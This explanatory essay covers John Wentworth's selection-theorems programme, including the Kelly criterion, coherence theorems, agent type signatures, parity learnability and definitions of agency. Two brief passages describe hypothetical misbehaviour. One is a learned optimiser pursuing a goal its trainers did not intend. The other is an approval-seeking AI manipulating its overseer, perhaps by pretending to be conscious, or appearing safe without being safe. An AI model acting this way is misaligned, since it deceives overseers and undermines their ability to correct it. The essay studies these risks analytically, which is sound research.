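# Selection theorems: inferring the structure of agents from the pressures that produced them

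## The question behind the programme and where it came from

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kinds of system a selection process tends to keep. Natural selection keeps some organisms, training keeps some settings of a neural network, and profit and loss determine which traders stay in a market. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed a research programme to collect such results and prove better ones.

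The programme began by asking what goals and world models are. Agents, such as people, cats or chess programs, are systems that seem to have both. Theorists usually describe a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, but they disagree about what is scored. Some theories score the results of bets, and others score whole states of the world. Wentworth thought neither fit human goals, because people care about things in their own mental models, such as trees or friends. It is similarly unclear what kind of thing a world model is. Wentworth borrowed a programmer's term and asked for the "type signature" of an agent, meaning what its parts are, what passes between them and how they are embedded in physical matter. The proposed method was to study the process that produced a system, and the surroundings in which it did so, and perhaps prove from these what the system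 must contain.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what internal structure an agent needs to act competently under uncertainty, and credits Wentworth for the style of argument. Engineers have known for decades how to build a good controller around a model of its surroundings, but that leaves open whether every good controller must contain such a model.

### Agents, environments and search

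An *agent* takes in observations and produces actions, and its *environment* is what it observes and acts on. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction for newcomers, uses the example of a robot that mops and polishes floors. The robot takes in camera images and produces movements, and the rooms are its environment. In Nayebi's formal version, an environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

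A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it has observed, and the rule may involve chance. Take a single choice between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Here a policy is just a number q, the probability of choosing L, and the overall chance of success is

V = q·u_L + (1 − q)·u_R.

If u_L is 0.8 and u_R is 0.3, a policy that chooses L three times in four succeeds 67.5% of the time. Always choosing L would raise that to 80%.

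A *utility function* U gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Actions rarely guarantee their outcomes, so theorists weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a)·U(o), summing over outcomes o.

This is the *expected utility* of action a, and an expected utility maximiser chooses the action for which it is highest. (If success scores 1 and failure 0, V above is simply the expected utility of the policy.)

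*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for changing these probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the mopping robot gives even odds that a floor is wet, and a glint shows on 80% of wet floors and 20% of dry ones. After the robot sees a glint, its probability that the floor is wet rises from 50% to 80%.

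Developers of modern AI mostly train policies rather than writing them by hand. They set up a neural network with very many adjustable parameters, define a loss that measures how badly it performs, and run *gradient descent*. At each step, an algorithm finds the direction in which changing the parameters θ would lower the loss L fastest and moves them a little that way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. *Natural selection* is also a search, but it doesn't compute a direction. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more descendants become more common.

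Sometimes a search finds a system that itself searches. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A system can therefore be useful without being an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably holds water in, but the cap does not search, because its designer did the searching when designing it. Evolution produced human brains, which do search when they plan. People also plan for different things from those evolution selects for, as when someone decides not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and say that it would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

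Their toy example shows how the same split could occur in a machine. Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead the agent to different places. Good performance in the original mazes therefore does not show which goal the agent has, and a theorem for inferring goals from training will need an assumption about how varied the training environments were.

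### From embedded agents to three posts

Standard models put the agent outside its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveyed the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it acts on. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is acting in the real world. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it, as textbook Bayesian updating requires. She can also think about and change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else.

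In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth argued that most of these difficulties reduce to one problem. An agent smaller than its world has to throw information away while keeping enough for reliable predictions, as a street map leaves out potholes and still gives correct distances. Wentworth also wanted a theory that could find the agents in a physical system, so that one could point to a human being and have a machine work out that person's values, and the later programme kept this goal.

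This was a change of direction from earlier theoretical work, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth argued that MIRI's researchers had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees and had treated understanding agents in general as secondary. For example, they studied agents that copy themselves in terms of logical systems that prove things about their successors. To Wentworth, copying looked like a first model of evolution, which could be developed by adding small errors to the copies and comparing the result with what real organisms do. He also conceded that MIRI was a very mixed organisation and still the best one at this sort of research.

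The programme appeared as three posts on LessWrong, an online forum. The first, on 28 September 2021, set out the idea and gave advice to potential contributors. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, on 30 September, surveyed results that already fitted the description. One was the Kelly criterion, under which gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate. Wentworth liked it because it shows who ends up with the money without arguing that anyone ought to value log wealth. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, on 1 October, listed conjectures, including that selection in complex environments produces systems with separate internal parts for goals and world models.

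Much of the mathematics was far older than the name. Nayebi traces it back through a 1970 theorem on regulators to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 work on expected utility. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* index page includes Wentworth's own February 2021 repair of the regulator theorem. The three posts added the proposal to treat these scattered results as partial answers to one question.

### Bacteria, markets and animals that stay put

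In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth traced the question to two systems, one from biology and one from finance.

The biological one was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds food by swimming up a chemical gradient. It runs in one direction, then tumbles and sets off in a random new one. It keeps running if the sugar concentration has been rising and tumbles if it has been falling. This requires a record of the recent past, which the cell keeps in chemical form. Contact with sugar shifts an internal signal, and an adaptation mechanism returns the signal to its baseline when the concentration holds steady, so the signal follows changes in concentration more than the concentration itself. Measurements at this scale are very noisy. According to *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems*, runs last a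 few seconds and the bacterium can sense gradients with a length scale of about a centimetre, thousands of times the length of the cell.

Wentworth observed that biologists describe *E. coli* in the language of agency, saying that the cell gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But their models are systems of equations for a cell with about 4,400 genes, and nothing in the equations is labelled "goal" or "world model". The question is whether there is a way to get from the equations to the goal. Wentworth wanted to know in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock does not. The answer has to exclude trivial solutions, because anything maximises *some* utility function. A bottle cap, for example, maximises a function that assigns a score of 1 to whatever the cap actually does.

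Experiments give mixed support to the idea that billions of generations have made the bacterium close to perfect, and that its insides can therefore be deduced from the best possible design. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) recall their earlier finding that the information a cell acquires limits how fast it can climb a gradient, and that *E. coli* climbs at close to that limit. They then compare the information in the cell's internal signal with the information available from molecules arriving at its receptors, and find that the cell captures far less than is available. The bacterium thus makes good use of the information it has but collects much less than physics would allow, so a theorem that assumed perfect sensing would not describe it accurately.

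In a comment on the founding post, Charlie Steiner raised a more basic doubt. He asked what would stop him from modelling people as holding plain beliefs on one occasion and probabilities on another. On this view, the choice of model depends on the modeller's purpose, and there is no fact for a theorem to discover. Wentworth replied that the system limits the choice. If a predictive model's probabilities form two separate peaks, a single best estimate with a margin of error will be misleading, however convenient it is. This seems right, but it shows only that some descriptions fit a system badly, not that one fits best.

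Financial markets raised a different question, whether the existing theory of ideal agents was correct. Markets offer almost no sure profits, and the standard theorems seem to imply that they should therefore have a single utility function, but they don't. Wentworth thought that when real agents don't match the mathematics of ideal agents, the first thing to doubt is the mathematics.

The third example appears in the founding post as an exercise. Animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains. Wentworth asked whether someone could turn this into a general theorem about agents, and *Understanding Selection Theorems* asks what it is about plants' lives that makes selection work against a central nervous system. Neither post supplies a proof, but the choice between L and R suggests how one might begin. If the two actions succeed equally often whatever the circumstances, no observation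 can improve the choice, so an organ that gathers and processes observations uses resources without any benefit. An animal that cannot move has fewer choices that depend on what it knows. To prove a theorem, one would have to measure how much an organism gains by acting on information and compare that with the resources needed to run a brain. The example is useful because it rules out any theory that predicts brains everywhere.

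### What the theorems were for

Rohin Shah, summarising the first post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that selection theorems help because they reveal likely properties of the agents we build. Wentworth replied that this left out the most important use, and ranked three areas of application: understanding human values, then agents that developers build by accident, then agents that they build on purpose. The ranking was tentative and, Wentworth wrote, depended on the route to advanced AI and on which half of the alignment problem turns out to be harder.

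Hubinger and colleagues call the two halves outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the objective used in training matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means that an optimiser which emerges from training pursues that objective. The agent that learned to seek red things would lack inner alignment.

Human values bear on the outer half of the problem. To infer what people want from what they do, a machine needs assumptions about how wants produce behaviour, and Wentworth thought the usual assumption, that people have utility functions, was false. Because natural selection produced humans, a theorem about what it produces could supply a better assumption and indicate how precise any approximation is likely to be. The inner half concerns agents built by accident. Theorems might identify both the training conditions under which optimisers arise and what to look for inside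 a trained network. For agents built on purpose, the benefit is knowing which architectures are likely to be viable.

The first post claimed that good enough theorems would get researchers "most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment". Shah asked how. He wrote that theorems might show that AI systems will turn out well by default, but if there is a real problem, he did not see how they would quickly lead to a solution. Wentworth replied that the main obstacle, both in choosing what to align an AI to and in detecting unwanted optimisers, is that researchers don't know what kind of thing they are dealing with. They don't know what sort of object human values are, so they cannot say what an AI should be aligned to, and they don't know what an unwanted optimiser would look like inside a network, so they cannot search for one. The argument depends on this diagnosis, so someone who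 thinks the hard part is getting a system to adopt a goal, even a perfectly specified one, will expect much less from the theorems.

*The Plan* uses the example of modularity, the division of a system into fairly separate parts, to explain why the programme seeks proofs rather than just training many networks and measuring them. Researchers could fit a curve relating a network's modularity to its architecture and task, and it would probably work well until an engineer tried something outside the range of the data, which engineers constantly do. An argument that shows why modularity arises can be reworked for the new case.

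A reviewer of the first post, writing as DragonGod, compared the programme's ambition to a classic result about sorting. A list of n items has n! possible orders, and each comparison between two items at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any method that sorts by comparison needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. The bound holds for every such program on every computer. A selection theorem of similar generality would still hold as AI technology changed. The analogy is somewhat generous to the programme, because sorting by comparison allows only a couple of basic operations and nobody has a similarly short list for minds.

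Wentworth expected the core ideas eventually to merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps even a single one. In the AXRP interview he compared this to Newton having to work out force, mass and acceleration together, because the relation between them confirmed that he had the right concepts. Agency, optimisation and world models might likewise be understood all at once. In 2021, the evidence for a merger was that the known theorems seemed to reach similar conclusions. Some of that agreement comes from their set-up, since several of the results in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* assume an agent that faces bets. The repaired regulator theorem is better evidence, because it arrives at Bayesian probabilities without involving bets. Wentworth's programme did not depend on a merger, however. He expected most theorems in the short to medium term to establish one feature of agents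 each, and thought that enough of them, on realistic assumptions, could together narrow down what an agent can be.

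## What a selection theorem says and what it assumes

A selection theorem has three parts: a selection pressure, a class of environments, and a condition that a system must meet for the pressure to favour it. Schematically:

*If a system does well by criterion S across the environments in class E, then it has property P.*

Wentworth allowed selection theorems that don't explicitly involve selection. Such a theorem describes the best systems for some task, and a separate argument is needed to show that evolution or training produces them.

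Wentworth wrote that a theorem identifies what selection favours in "some broad class of environments". Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who analysed the form a few weeks later, pointed out that this class is one of the theorem's hypotheses. A selection process can penalise a flaw only if the system meets a situation where the flaw does harm. For example, only a maze with a blue door could weed out the agent that learned to seek red things. A broader class exposes more flaws, so P becomes easier to prove, but anyone who applies the theorem must then show that the real system faced all those situations. Shimi therefore recommended the smallest class that still makes the proof work, although Wentworth's wording makes breadth sound like a merit.

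Adding environments to E weakens the theorem, because it strengthens the assumption that a single system does well in every environment in E. Elsewhere in mathematics, covering more cases usually makes a theorem better, as when a theorem about right-angled triangles is extended to all triangles.

### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is short enough to work through in full. A gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.6. The rounds are independent, and the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time, so a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After T rounds with k wins, wealth is

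W_T = W_0·(1 + f)^k·(1 − f)^(T − k).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. As the rounds accumulate, the share of wins k/T converges to 0.6 with probability 1, so the growth of log wealth per round converges to

g(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

The derivative, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability p > 0.5, the best stake is 2p − 1. Staking 20% makes log wealth grow by about 0.020 a round, while staking 50% makes it shrink by about 0.034. After 100 rounds with 60 wins, a gambler who stakes 20% has about 7.5 times the starting sum, and one who stakes 50% has about 3% of it.

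The selection pressure here is the growth of wealth. The environments are sequences of independent bets on which a gambler can stake any amount up to their total wealth, and the property is betting as if to maximise expected log wealth. This property is behavioural, so a gambler who stakes 20% purely out of habit also has it.

The gambler who stakes 50% has not necessarily made a mistake. Expected wealth grows by 10% a round at that stake and by only 4% at the Kelly stake. Staking everything gives the highest expected growth, 20% a round, but the chance of having any money left after 100 rounds is then about one in 15 billion trillion. The average is high because it includes that tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A person who cared only about expected money could knowingly accept these odds, and the theorem doesn't show that preference to be wrong. It implies only that such people will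 almost surely end up with less money than Kelly bettors. In a market where traders have influence in proportion to their wealth, the Kelly bettors will eventually have nearly all the influence.

### Broad and robust optima

Theorems also differ in which good systems they cover. The Kelly bet has a single optimum among fixed stakes, so a theorem about that optimum covers all optima. A neural network usually has a huge number of parameter settings that perform about equally well, and few interesting properties hold for all of them. A theorem might instead cover *most* optima, but this requires a way to weight them, and the weights should match how often the real search reaches each one.

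Wentworth expected the most important results to concern optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is *broad* if small changes to the system's parameters cost little, as when most small mutations leave an organism nearly as fit. It is *robust* if small changes to the environment cost little. The Kelly bet shows that these can come apart:

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of log wealth per round, p = 0.6 | The same if p falls to 0.55 |
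|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | about 0 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.015 | −0.016 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.034 | −0.089 |

The optimum at 20% is fairly broad, since a gambler who bets 10% or 30% still gets nearly three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. But it is not very robust to changes in the odds. If the chance of winning drops to 0.55, a gambler who bets 20% stops making gains, while one who bets 10% still gains, but more slowly. When the odds drift, the survivors may well be more cautious than the theorem for fixed odds predicts.

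Wentworth cared about breadth because natural selection and gradient descent proceed by small steps, so they cannot reach an excellent design if everything close to it performs badly. Robustness mattered to Wentworth because real selection tests systems in a limited sample of situations, so chance differences between samples should favour designs that tolerate variation. Wentworth also hoped to use breadth to explain why evolved systems have separate modules.

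### From a better alternative to a selected one

"No series of bets can drain this agent's money" is a selection criterion, while natural selection and gradient descent are mechanisms that enforce criteria. Every mechanism has some criterion, explicit in a training loss and implicit in fitness, but a criterion can be stated even if no process enforces it.

Shimi observed that most existing theorems derive conclusions about behaviour from selection criteria, because people tend to start with the behaviour they want and look for a criterion that forces it. This is legitimate, but it risks assuming the conclusion. For conclusions about structure, Shimi thought it was better to start from selection mechanisms. There is nearly always some improvised system that lacks the structure but performs just as well, so the theorem has to show that the mechanism seldom finds such a system. The conclusion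 can then only be probabilistic, for example that most of the systems a mechanism selects have separate world models.

A theorem that starts from a criterion needs an argument to connect it to a real process. The usual one runs as follows:

1. A system lacks property P.
2. Some available alternative therefore does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.
3. The search can reach that alternative.
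4. Selection is strong enough to prefer it.
5. So selection replaces the first system, and eventually produces one with P.

Coherence theorems, which concern choices that avoid certain losses, supply only the second step. In the founding post, Wentworth drew the conclusion from that step with the qualifier "all else equal". The follow-up survey is more explicit that the search must be able to find the better strategies.

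The last step also has a gap. The alternative in step 2 beats the original system, but it may lack P as well. If the number of possible systems is finite, repeated replacement must end at a system that nothing dominates, which has P. If the number is infinite, the replacements might never end. In either case, the search must be able to make every replacement in the sequence, so a single one it can't make can stop it.

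The Kelly bet illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose two gamblers bet on the same rounds, one staking 20% of their money each time and the other 10%. The first is certain to pull ahead eventually, but has only about a 70% chance of being richer after 100 rounds, and about a 95% chance after 1,000. A selection process that stopped after 100 rounds would often keep the wrong gambler. In evolution, too, chance can outweigh a slight advantage, especially in small populations. A better strategy may also have drawbacks that the theorem leaves out, such as requiring a larger brain that uses more energy.

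To apply a theorem, one must show that the selection it assumes occurs and that the environments have the form it requires. The coherence theorems, for example, need situations that one can describe as bets, including the particular bets on which each flaw would lead to a loss. Shimi's list of ways to break a theorem mirrors these requirements. A critic can show that the real process selects differently from the modelled one, that it easily finds systems without the property, or, if the theorem rests on a sample of possible systems, that the real search draws a different sample. Researchers could test several of these objections by experiment, which is useful for a programme made up mostly of proofs. Shimi could not supply a method for the last step, which is working out what an abstract conclusion such as "has a model" refers to in an actual brain or network.

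### What a local search can reach

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of trained networks, challenged the third premise in a comment on Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*. The update had recommended singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss, as the right mental picture of learning. Bushnaq replied that the basic theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which tries every possible parameter setting on all the data. Evolution and gradient descent are local, meaning they use information only about systems close to the ones they already have.

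Suppose a solution consists of 1,000 pieces that do nothing useful until all of them are in place. Bushnaq estimated that a local search would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c depends on the algorithm. If the search can instead learn the solution in chunks that each improve performance a little, the size of the largest chunk determines roughly how long it takes. With chunks of at most 50 pieces, the search would need about e^(50c) steps. If c were 0.1, each chunk of 50 would take about 150 steps and all twenty would take about 3,000, while finding the whole solution at once would take more than 10^43. Bushnaq called this a conjecture that had been neither worked out properly nor tested.

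If it is right, an optimum may have a large region of good variants around it and still be out of reach because the routes into that region are narrow. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) offers some recent support for treating access as a separate factor. It models the late stage of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material, and finds that the process, once settled, approximates a Bayesian learner adjusted for how accessible each region is.

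The claim about chunks has a more rigorous counterpart. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study networks that learn a function of a few unknown inputs out of d. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates the direction of each step from a random sample of examples.) They compare two targets built from four inputs that are each +1 or −1:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
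- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first target is much easier to learn, although it looks more complicated, because the network can start by learning z₁ alone and each later term then adds only one new input. To learn the second, it has to find all four inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues define a function's *leap* as the largest number of new inputs the learner must add at once when it adds them in the best order. The first target has leap 1 and the second has leap 4. They conjecture that training takes roughly d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps for leap 1, and prove a version for two-layer networks under technical assumptions. With 100 inputs, that is about a hundred steps for the first target and a million for the second, ignoring constants. For a fixed number of inputs, the time is exponential in the leap, much as Bushnaq guessed.

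Bushnaq's hard case is subset parity. Someone secretly picks a subset of the positions in a string of n bits, and the learner must say whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If the secret positions are 1, 4 and 5, the answer for 10011 is "odd". A learner who has worked out positions 1 and 4 but missed 5 is right on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than guessing, so selection cannot reward partial progress.

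The case is clean because a small, simple solution exists. According to *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, an undergraduate could find the secret subset from about 2n examples by solving a system of linear equations, then set the weights of a small network by hand to compute the answer. Gradient training cannot find those weights in any reasonable time. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a version of this for subsets that make up a fixed share of the bits. If the learner receives only gradients averaged over the examples, even exponentially small worst-case errors in those gradients keep it from succeeding in a polynomial number of steps. The averaging matters because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that networks trained on one example at a time can learn parity, though they used unorthodox networks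 that imitate other algorithms.

When the secret subset is small, ordinary networks do learn it, and they do better than random search. This corrects one detail of Bushnaq's account, that a local search on such problems does no better than a random walk. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with secret subsets of up to four. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. If the networks had been searching at random, some should have succeeded early, but in a million trials none did. Barak and colleagues show that training was steadily strengthening the right solution even though the loss did not reveal it. The number of steps still grew roughly as the string length n raised to a multiple of the subset's size, close to the known lower limit, so large subsets remain impractical.

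Parity becomes far easier to learn if training rewards intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of eight bits into seven steps, each combining two values. When the loss covers every step and training supplies the correct earlier values, their simplified transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) learns the task in a single update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of all the bits in a string when the network learns the intermediate steps. Partial hints can also help. In a task from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit problem that is much easier to learn.

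This complicates Shimi's advice to keep the class of environments small. A class that contains only the final task may be enough to prove that the best system has some structure, but give the search no way to build it. To make the structure reachable, one may have to add simpler tasks that reward its parts, and then show that the real system met those too. The simpler tasks need not look much like the final one. For example, *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* points out that a language model that learned linear algebra from mathematical texts might find the secret subset by reasoning, even though direct training on parity examples would not have taught it to.

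## What an agent's type signature is

Programmers often describe a function by the kind of thing it accepts and the kind it returns. *What are "type signatures"?* gives the example of a function that adds 3 to a number, which has the type signature number → number. Functions that double a number or subtract 17 from it have the same signature. A function that counts the letters in a word has the signature word → number. A signature shows which inputs a function can take and where its output can be used, though it doesn't identify the function. Trying to double a word, for example, is a type error.

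Wentworth wanted a richer version of this for agents. The founding post splits it into three questions:

- **Representation:** what are the agent's high-level parts, and what kind of data structure can represent each?
- **Interfaces:** what passes between the parts, and between them and the environment?
- **Embedding:** how do the parts relate to the physical system underneath?

An old-fashioned thermostat set to 20°C contains a strip of two metals that bends as the air cools, until it touches a contact and closes the heater's circuit. The representation consists of two temperatures, the reading and the set point, and a rule that compares them. The interfaces are that the air around the sensor determines the reading, and that the rule takes both temperatures and sends "on" or "off" to the heater. In the embedding, the reading is the bend of the strip, the set point is the position of the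 contact, and "on" is a closed circuit. A digital thermostat has the same representation and interfaces but a different embedding, since it stores both temperatures in a chip.

A selection theorem usually assumes some of these answers and derives others. Coherence theorems, for instance, assume that the interface consists of bets and derive a representation in terms of probabilities and utilities.

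Nothing in the thermostat represents what the heater does. If an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on in a cold room and leave it running.

### An agent as a function of a model

Scott Garrabrant proposed a signature for systems that do things on purpose in *(A → B) → A* (2018). The title is the signature:

- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
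- B is the set of possible outcomes.
- A → B is a function from actions to outcomes, in other words a model of what each action leads to.
- (A → B) → A is the whole agent, which takes such a model and returns an action.

Suppose the actions are L and R and the outcomes are success and failure. There are four possible models: both actions succeed, only L does, only R does, or neither does. An agent assigns an action to each model, so 2⁴ = 16 different agents fit the formula. Four of them choose the successful action whenever only one succeeds. Another four choose the failing action in those cases, and two ignore the model and always do the same thing. The formula therefore puts almost no limit on what the agent aims at.

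The example also shows that agents discard information. With four models and only two actions, some models must lead to the same action, and something similar holds whenever there are at least two possible outcomes. Garrabrant thought this mattered in games, where each player's choice depends on the other's and so seems to depend on itself. This circular dependence makes sense only if the choices ignore some information about consequences. Garrabrant also suggested, as more of a stretch, that gradient descent nearly fits the formula, because it takes in how small changes would affect the loss and returns a small change. On that reading, the process that selects agents has roughly the same type signature as an agent.

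Garrabrant read the arrows mainly as causes, so that an action happens because of what it leads to. Wentworth explained that this doesn't require the future to cause the past, because the action depends on a *model* of later events and not on the events themselves. The model can be wrong. If the agent k acts on the model f while the world works according to t, the agent aims at the outcome f(k(f)) but gets t(k(f)).

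The formula leaves out where the model comes from. *riffing on the agent type* (2022), a response to Wentworth's call for contributions, adds a second function that uses observations to choose a forecast and passes it to the function that chooses an action. The formula also leaves out memory and doesn't specify what kinds of thing the actions and outcomes are.

Another question is how an agent with this type signature can be embedded in low-level physics. Wentworth described low-level physics as something like a giant causal network, and nothing in such a network takes a model as its input. He hoped that abstraction would connect the two descriptions. For example, someone who plays chess online against a program is affected by the voltages in billions of transistors only through the program's moves. The player can predict those moves fairly well just by assuming that the program works out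 where each move leads and picks the best. Wentworth conjectured that, for some chunks of the world, a model with the signature (A → B) → A summarises nearly all the information about them that reaches distant places. Selection theorems would then show when selection produces such chunks.

### What goals are about

A utility function also has a type signature, input → number. The input could be the outcome of a bet, a state of the world, a whole history of such states (which would let an agent care how a result came about), or variables in the agent's own model.

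Wentworth complained that economists and AI researchers cite coherence theorems to justify utilities over states or histories that the agent cannot bet on. Edouard Harris objected in a comment that one can still treat the agent as choosing between lotteries over those states. Wentworth replied that the modeller must then get the probabilities from somewhere else, and they need not be the agent's own. With real bets, the agent's trade-offs reveal its probabilities, much as stock option prices reveal the market's probabilities for a future share price.

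Wentworth favoured variables in the agent's own model as the inputs to human goals. *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that these inputs are *latent variables*, which a person infers rather than observes, such as trees or another person's happiness. It rules out observations, because people want their friends to be happy and not just to look happy, and complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Although latent variables belong to a person's model, people care about the true values of these variables, including many they will never learn.

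This makes human goals hard to teach to a machine. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If mass killings appear only in pictures of news reports, the AI may learn that people want killings kept out of the news. Watching what people do wouldn't fully solve this, because nobody's choices reveal how much they value the happiness of someone they cannot affect. Some latent variables also don't correspond to anything real, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

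*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell, describes, as an extreme case, a program whose beliefs and goals are all about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The program's input, however, comes from a light sensor in an office, and its output drives a motor. It would be a valid Bayesian agent, but its predictions would mostly be wrong. So an account of goals also has to explain how the variables in a model come to match things in the world. Wentworth and Lorell show how an agent can act on a utility that depends on too much to compute in full. To order lunch, it needs only the *difference* in expected utility between two dishes, and nearly everything else it cares about cancels out.

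Wentworth recommended Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) as a better treatment of these signatures than the founding post. It assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment and defines four sets: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. Four maps connect them. *Observe* turns environmental states into observations, *orient* uses observations to update internal states, *decide* turns internal states into actions, and *execute* gives the effect of actions on the environment. A goal can score members of any of the sets:

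| What the goal scores | Hubinger and Xu's example | The thermostat's goal, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | A machine that maximises the number of paperclips | The room is at 20°C |
| Observations | A game-playing program that values seeing a high score | The sensor registers 20°C |
| Internal states | A robot that cares only about being happy | The strip is bent as it would be at 20°C |
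| Actions | A robot that just wants to twitch | Heat when the strip is in its "cold" state (scores internal states too) |

Hubinger and Xu find the first and last readings of the thermostat strained. It responds only to the air right around its sensor, so the temperature of the whole room is a poor fit. Each observation corresponds to exactly one internal state, so the middle two readings are equally simple, and even a thermostat has no unique answer. People are easier to classify. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, a goal about the environment explains this directly, while a goal about observations needs a special dislike of seeing herself go in.

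The classification describes how an agent models itself and its surroundings, so its "environmental states" are close to Wentworth's latent variables and can fail in a similar way. For example, if Alice values states of a three-dimensional world and then discovers a fourth dimension, applying her old utility function is a type error.

Goals can also be about the maps. An AI that picks whichever action will get the most approval has a reason to manipulate its overseer, perhaps by pretending to be conscious. Hubinger and Xu contrast this AI with one that tries to have the *decide* map its overseer would most approve of. The overseer would disapprove of an openly manipulative map, but might still approve of one that only looked safe.

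Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The paper rejects the assumption that goals produce scores. An architect with a cathedral in mind may be unable to score every other possible cathedral, but can still see what to change next. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because it isn't clear what a world model is. The idea does fit the thermostat, whose set point and reading are both temperatures and whose rule only has to compare them.

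### Rocks, bacteria and language models

A signature is useful only if some things don't have it. A rock satisfies the bare formula, since a function that returns the same action for every model has the right type. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives a stricter definition, roughly that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes direction. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would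 not change size if the pipe were wider.

The thermostat fails this test too, as the swapped heater showed. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat trained AI systems similarly: a policy that no longer learns generally fails, while the training process passes. This suits the study of selection because it attributes much of a simple system's goal-directedness to whatever selected it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) helps to show that the test can miss agency. A brain keeps its capacity for agency when something prevents the body from acting, but an experimenter who watched only the body would see no adaptation.

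A calculator gives the same digits whatever anyone does with them, so it fails. *E. coli* is a less clear case. If sugar started to contain an undetectable poison, a single cell would presumably keep swimming towards it, while a population might evolve to avoid it. In this respect, the cell is like the thermostat. But biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits to make it follow a different chemical, which suggests that what the cell seeks is at least partly separate from how it swims.

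A base language model, a network trained only to predict how text continues, has a signature like text → probabilities for the next piece of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had one continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to David, but much less sense to attribute them to the network. David fits (A → B) → A because he acts on what he expects a reference to lead to. The network does not need that signature to predict him. Marks and colleagues leave open whether assistants built from such networks have any agency beyond the character they present.

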